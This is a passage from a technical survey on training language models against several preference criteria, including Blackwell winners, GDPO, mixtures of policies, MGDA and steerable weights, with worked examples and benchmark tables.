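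Who sets the weights may not matter much when the criteria rarely conflict. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge model chose for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. Across three models, the fixed set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and usefulness differed by no more than a point. Similar scores do not show that either weighting matches what people want, because a test with few hard trade-offs would give similar scores for many different weights.

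### A target for each attribute instead of weights

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) ask people which of two options is better on each attribute separately, rather than asking for numerical ratings. Instead of fixing weights, they specify a target set $S$ of acceptable win-rate combinations. For example, a self-driving car might have to win at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed against any alternative.

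The solution, which they call the Blackwell winner after the mathematician David Blackwell, can be a random mixture of options. Let $P(\pi,\pi')$ list the win rates of mixture $\pi$ against mixture $\pi'$, one for each attribute, and let $\rho$ measure the distance from that list to the target set. The Blackwell winner is

$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \rho\big(P(\pi,\pi'),S\big).$$

In words, find the rival against which each mixture falls furthest short of the target, then choose the mixture whose worst shortfall is smallest.

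Suppose 70% of people find car A more comfortable than car B, and 70% find B faster than A. An option wins 50% of comparisons against itself.

| Option | Comfort and speed against A | Comfort and speed against B | Worst shortfall from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% | 10 points |
| Always B | 30%, 70% | 50%, 50% | 10 points |
| A half the time, B half the time | 40%, 60% | 60%, 40% | None |

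The even mixture is the only one that meets the target. No weighted sum would select it alone, because A wins if comfort has more weight, B wins if speed does, and all the options tie if the weights are equal. Bhatia and colleagues prove that target sets can reproduce the result of any fixed weights, but that the reverse is not always true.

Researchers tested the idea with five simulated driving styles. Fifty people compared every pair on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, caution and collision risk, and said which car they would rather ride in. Style C won the overall comparison and also won under all nine sets of attribute weights the researchers tried, including the average of the weights people said they used.

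Before collecting the data, the researchers chose two target sets that emphasised safety. One required a minimum win rate on each attribute. The other required at least 25% on each, and the win rates for low aggressiveness and low collision risk had to add up to at least 90%. Each target set produced a mixture of driving styles, and 41 people compared these mixtures with the original five styles.

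66% of people preferred the mixture from the second target to C ($p = 0.03$), but 71% preferred C to the mixture from the first target. The study shows that a target set can lead to an option people like better than anything a weighted sum selected, but a plausible target can also lead to a worse one. Since the researchers tried two targets and one succeeded, the evidence is weaker than the $p$-value suggests.

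Mixing also affects a chatbot's users differently from the car's passengers. The simulated car switched between styles during a journey, so each passenger experienced a blend. A chatbot that alternated between the two bridge answers would give half its users clumsy sentences and the other half an invented date.

The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of options, which rules out treating every possible chatbot answer as an option. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models by requiring the same win rate on every criterion, which reduces the target set to a minimum rule. For each prompt, the algorithm compares answers from the model in training with answers from its starting version, finds the criterion on which the model does worst, and trains it to improve there. It gives extra weight to the rival answers that are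 hardest to beat. The method still works when a judge's preferences on a criterion form a cycle, and it outperformed the alternatives tested in the paper on instruction following and general chat.

Requiring the same win rate on every criterion removes the need to choose weights, but it treats all the criteria as equally important. If a rubric asks for a correct date and a tidy layout, and the model does slightly worse on layout, all the training on that prompt goes towards improving layout. A developer who thinks the date matters more would have to set a higher target for it, and pairwise labels on each attribute do not show how much higher.

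## How can training keep the attributes separate?

Even when a developer has attribute scores and has chosen how to weight them, training can discard much of that information. Reinforcement learning may give answers with different scores the same training signal, and DPO reduces the scores to a winner and a loser. Researchers have changed both the algorithms and the training pairs to prevent this.

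### Different totals, the same signal

GRPO measures how many standard deviations each answer's score lies above or below the mean for its prompt. Developers with several rewards usually add them up first. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each of which can earn one point for honesty and one for fluency, and the first earns nothing.

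| | Second answer earns one point | Second answer earns both points |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Signal from GRPO | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Signal from GDPO | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO pushes the model equally hard in both cases, although the second answer is better on two attributes in one case and on only one in the other. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them:

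$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

where $r_{k,j}$ is answer $j$'s score on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight. A last step rescales these sums across a whole batch of prompts, so that the signal doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO helps when an answer wins on several attributes at once, but does much less when attributes conflict. Of the two bridge answers, one scores 5 for honesty and 2 for fluency, and the other scores 1 and 5. Their totals are 7 and 6, so GRPO favours the honest one. With only two answers, GDPO turns every lead into the same 1.41-point gap. The honest answer's 4-point lead in honesty and its 3-point deficit in fluency then cancel, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and say that GDPO would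 find a difference that GRPO misses. With equal weights, the normalised rewards cancel there too.

### Correctness against length

The experiments used rewards for things a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct, follows a format or stays within a length limit. Some of the results are below. The tool-calling model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests in the other two rows used DeepSeek-R1-7B.

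| Test | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Correct answers | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Programming (CodeContests), three rewards | Test cases passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Over the length limit | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Programs with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

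Before training, the mathematics model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its answers. Both methods made answers shorter but reduced accuracy, GDPO by 2.3 percentage points and GRPO by 5.2. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which also distinguishes reward totals of 1 and 2. However, a model trained that way never produced the correct format in the tool-calling test.

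Liu and colleagues also tested whether the weights control the trade-off by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the mathematics model exceeded the limit, so halving the weight did not halve its effect. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Length is much easier to learn than correctness. When a smaller model was trained with equal weights on both, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped at first.

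A threshold rule, which gave an answer the length reward only if it was also correct, worked better. Under this rule, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit, and changes to the weight had more predictable effects. Unlike a test that reports one average score, these tests measured the trade-off between accuracy and length. But the developers set the weights and the threshold, so the experiments provide no evidence about how people would make that trade-off.

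### Separate policies instead of combined rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, which is clear from its formula. If the answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2 for honesty and 0.5 for fluency, then with equal weights one point of fluency counts as much as four points of honesty. The ratio may differ on the next prompt. Liang and colleagues also object that conflicting rewards still compete within a single update to the model.

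One method trains a separate policy (a way of answering) for each reward, along with a "negative" policy that learns to write answers that fail on at least one reward. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which one the network follows. At each step of an answer, every policy scores each possible next token, or piece of text. The system adds up the scores using weights that the developer can change after training, and subtracts a share of the negative policy's score.

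Suppose the honesty policy scores "uncertain" at 3 and "1874" at 1, while the fluency policy scores them at 1 and 2. If we leave out the negative policy and weight these two equally, "uncertain" gets 2 and "1874" gets 1.5. With a weight of 0.2 on honesty and 0.8 on fluency, "uncertain" gets 1.4 and "1874" gets 1.8, so the invented date becomes more likely.

In theory, this leads to much the same compromise as adding up the rewards. With the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model $\mu$, the best policy for reward $R_k$ is proportional to $\mu\,e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

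$$\prod_k \big(\mu\, e^{\eta R_k}\big)^{\alpha_k} = \mu\, e^{\eta \sum_k \alpha_k R_k} \quad\text{if } \sum_k \alpha_k = 1,$$

which is the best policy for the weighted sum. The equality holds for whole answers and perfectly trained policies, so mixing token by token only approximates it. The main advantage is that a developer can change the weights without retraining, although training still needs some weights because the mixture writes the practice answers.

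On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.7 overall with separate policies and 45.0 with GDPO, the best alternative. Much of that gain came from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, correct formatting rose from 27.7% with the best alternative to 81.3%, while accuracy rose from 30.8% to 33.0%. For a second model, the reported lead is 8.0 points, but one of the averages behind it doesn't match the figures it summarises. The lead is 2.6 points when recalculated in the same way as the rest of the table.

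Liang and colleagues tested control over the trade-off with only three sets of weights, each giving 0.55 to one reward and 0.25 to the other two. Each reward's measure was highest when that reward had the largest weight. The best correctness score was 31.5% and the best format score was 98.1%, both close to the main results on the same tests (31.1% and 99.3%). The weights seem to change behaviour in the intended direction, but this test does not show that they can change it by much.

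### A separate DPO loss for each attribute

DPO can also keep attributes separate if each has its own labels. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) splits UltraFeedback into four preference datasets, one for each attribute GPT-4 had scored. For each attribute, it compares all six pairs of the four answers to each prompt and keeps the pairs whose scores differ. Under this scheme, the two bridge answers would appear with opposite winners in an honesty dataset and a fluency dataset, so the conflict would remain in the data.

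Each dataset has its own DPO loss. At every training step, the algorithm computes the change to the model's parameters that would reduce each loss fastest, then combines these changes into one update. A plain average can make one attribute worse because the others outnumber it. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead searches for an update that improves every attribute.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Instruction following and fluency would both improve fastest with a change of (3, 1), and honesty would improve fastest with a change of (−1, 1). The next table shows how much a small step in each combined direction would improve each attribute.

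| Combined direction | Instruction following | Fluency | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average: (1.67, 1) | 6 | 6 | −0.67 |
| MGDA: (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MGDA gives honesty three-quarters of the total weight. It calculates that figure only from the directions and sizes of the three changes, so the weight doesn't reflect how much anyone values honesty. Someone who cared moderately about honesty might prefer the plain average, which gains a lot on two attributes and loses a little on the third.

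Vári-Kakas and colleagues modify MGDA by dividing each attribute's change by its current loss before calculating the weights, which gives more influence to attributes where the model has more left to learn. They acknowledge that the algorithm determines the trade-offs when no preferences are stated. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best answer to each prompt in UltraFeedback. The figures below are wins minus losses, in percentage points, for a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

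| Training method | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| One dataset, labelled by total score | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Four losses, plain average | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Four losses, modified MGDA | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

Keeping the losses separate helped on three attributes, but most of the differences were small. In a separate judgement of overall quality, modified MGDA gained 2.3 points over the starting model, the only significant improvement for this model. Reporting each attribute shows sacrifices that an overall score would not. However, the test shows only one compromise per method and doesn't measure whether people would want it. UltraFeedback's attributes also overlap, so it may contain fewer conflicts than a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

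Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that the separate datasets still discard the sizes of the differences. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) adds a method for choosing which attribute to ask about for each pair, which could make labelling cheaper. It reports the score of the lowest-scoring attribute as well as the average, so that a loss on one of the five attributes is visible even when the other four improve.

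### Keeping only the pairs on which attributes agree

A simpler response to conflict is to remove it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, consider a dataset in which each pair has a label for just one attribute. They assume that overall quality is the plain average of the attributes. With four attributes, the winner's lead on the labelled one is then four times its overall lead, minus its leads on the other three. Those three leads show whether the label is a good guide to overall quality, and the method estimates them as follows:

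1. Train a small reward model on the labels for each attribute.
2. Use these models to estimate the winner's lead on the attributes that its label does not cover, with a correction for length.
3. Put the leads on a common scale from −1 to 1 and add them up.
4. Keep the 30% of pairs with the highest totals and train on them with ordinary DPO.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on versions of UltraFeedback in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels contradicted the overall preference. The table gives win rates at the 30% level on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length.

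| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0% |
| The 30% with the most conflict | 12.5% |
| All pairs, each labelled on one attribute | 16.4% |
| A random 30% | 18.8% |
| All pairs, labelled by GPT-4's overall score | 20.0% |
| All pairs, labelled by the average attribute score | 22.2% |
| The 30% with the most agreement | 24.7% |

Training on the selected pairs worked better than even training on the full dataset with labels based on all four scores. Agreement may not fully explain this result, because a high total also requires large leads, and clear differences in quality are easier to learn from.

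This selection does remove most of the cases that reveal trade-offs. A dataset made up entirely of pairs in which one answer is better on every attribute would fit a person who valued honesty fifty times as much as fluency, and it would fit someone with the opposite priorities equally well. (The method doesn't remove every conflict, since a pair with leads of 1, 1 and −0.5 has a higher total than one with three leads of 0.4.)

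The most conflicting pairs gave a poor result when each label recorded the winner on one attribute and DPO treated it as the winner overall. In these pairs, the other attributes mostly favoured the loser, so the model was learning to prefer answers that were worse on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such data has negative value for learning, but discarding the pairs could lose useful information. If annotators had judged them as a whole, their verdicts would have been among the most informative in the dataset about attribute weights.

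All the tests measured overall win rates. A model that answers well when the attributes favour the same answer can score highly on these tests, regardless of what it does when honesty and fluency conflict.

### Building pairs around one criterion

Developers can also create pairs in which the reason for the label is known in advance. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts to which the criterion might apply, and several models write 20 answers to each. One judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, while a second judge scores its overall quality without seeing the criterion.

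The method keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion have clearly higher overall scores than those that don't. It then compares the two scores within each pair. If the chosen answer leads by $\Delta_A$ on the criterion and by $\Delta_B$ overall, the pair's attribution ratio is

$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}.$$

The method keeps a pair only if one answer's lead on the criterion, divided by its overall lead, is at least 0.6. A lead of 2 on the criterion and 5 overall gives 0.4, which suggests that something else explains most of the difference, so the method discards the pair. However, a high ratio is weaker evidence than it appears. An answer could lead by 4 on citing sources and by 3 overall because it is better written, and the method would still keep the pair.

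The results for an 8-billion-parameter model were good for the amount of data. The comparison model learned from about 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Test | Starting model | HelpSteer3 | Criterion-based pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 (20,000 pairs) |
| Creative writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 (20,000 pairs) |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 (2,000 pairs) |
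| Chinese law (PLawBench) | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 (6,000 pairs) |

Both judges contributed. On the law test, choosing pairs with the criterion judge alone gave 44.1, and with the overall judge alone, 42.5. There were few medical pairs, but producing them took 5.38 million calls to the judges.

The chosen answer must be better both on the criterion and overall. If the criterion were "admit uncertainty", the pair of bridge answers could stay in the data only if the second judge preferred the honest answer to the fluent one. The finished data therefore never favours the answer that does worse on the criterion, even if the judge thinks another attribute should sometimes outweigh the criterion. The test for prompts also removes situations in which meeting the criterion lowers quality about as much as it raises it, and those close cases would be the most useful for estimating its weight.

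If two criteria oppose each other, such as brevity and completeness, each would always win in its own pairs. Wang and colleagues list conflicts between independent objectives as unresolved. DPO doesn't receive the criterion either, so it trains the model on the finished pairs as ordinary chosen and rejected answers. The method makes no explicit assumption about attribute weights, but the second judge's overall verdict implicitly weights the attributes. The tests measured performance on each benchmark rather than trade-offs.

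### Choosing the weights after training

All of these methods except the mixture of policies fix a compromise between attributes during training. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced directional preference alignment, which trains one model to follow whatever weights appear in its instructions. A user might ask it to maximise 0.8 times helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity, which makes removing one point of verbosity worth 0.75 points of helpfulness.

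Training repeats two steps. In the first, the researchers pick a random weight for each attribute and have the model write 16 answers to a prompt. A reward model scores each answer separately on every attribute, and the researchers keep the answer with the highest weighted total. In the second step, they fine-tune the model on the answers they kept, with the weights included in the instructions. Suppose a long answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one scores 70 and 40. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the short answer has the higher total, 32 to 28. With weights of 1 and 0, the long answer does, 80 to 70. Fine-tuning on examples of both kinds trains the model to connect the weights with the answers.

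Wang and colleagues tested a steerable 7-billion-parameter model at ten settings and plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity to measure the trade-off directly. The curve was better than the single point reached by a DPO-trained model. However, the reward model that scored these answers had also guided the training. When GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, the steerable model was only competitive with the DPO model.

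Later methods use reinforcement learning for the same purpose. *One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes aligning a model with one fixed preference from making it controllable, so that its behaviour varies with the user's stated preferences. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the prompt and rewards the model with the matching weighted sum. It chooses the training weights adversarially instead of drawing them all at random.

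A percentage weight has no fixed meaning unless the scores share a scale. If the harmlessness scores were twice as spread out, with everything else the same, "80% harmless, 20% helpful" would act like 89% and 11% on the old scale, even though the user would see the same instruction.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested how reliably a weight controls behaviour. They used MODPO, a version of DPO that trains a separate model for each weight. MODPO trains on pairs labelled for helpfulness and uses a reward model to account for a second attribute. They measured how often the two attributes favoured different answers and compared this with whether training improved both.

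| Second attribute | Source of scores | Pairs in conflict with helpfulness | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Conciseness | People | 77.4% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | None |

For the human scores, the conflict rate was a good guide to which attributes had to be traded off. There was a trade-off between conciseness and helpfulness, but correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, so a user would gain little from trading one for the other.

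The GPT-4 results were misleading at first because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers. When the researchers generated new answers with limits on repetition, both attributes' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent conflict may have come from how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the same weight can have different effects depending on the data and the generation settings, so developers need to measure what each setting does.

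Supplying the weights when the model is used postpones the choice and passes part of it to the user, but it doesn't help users find out what their weights are. In the PRISM conversations, the priorities people stated were only weakly linked to the attributes they rewarded, and experiments on choice suggest that people's weights may depend on how someone asks about them. A developer also has to set a default for everyone who never changes the weights, and decide how far a user may lower the weight on harmlessness. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that the same control can make a model less safe, and argue that the people affected should decide which trade-offs it offers.
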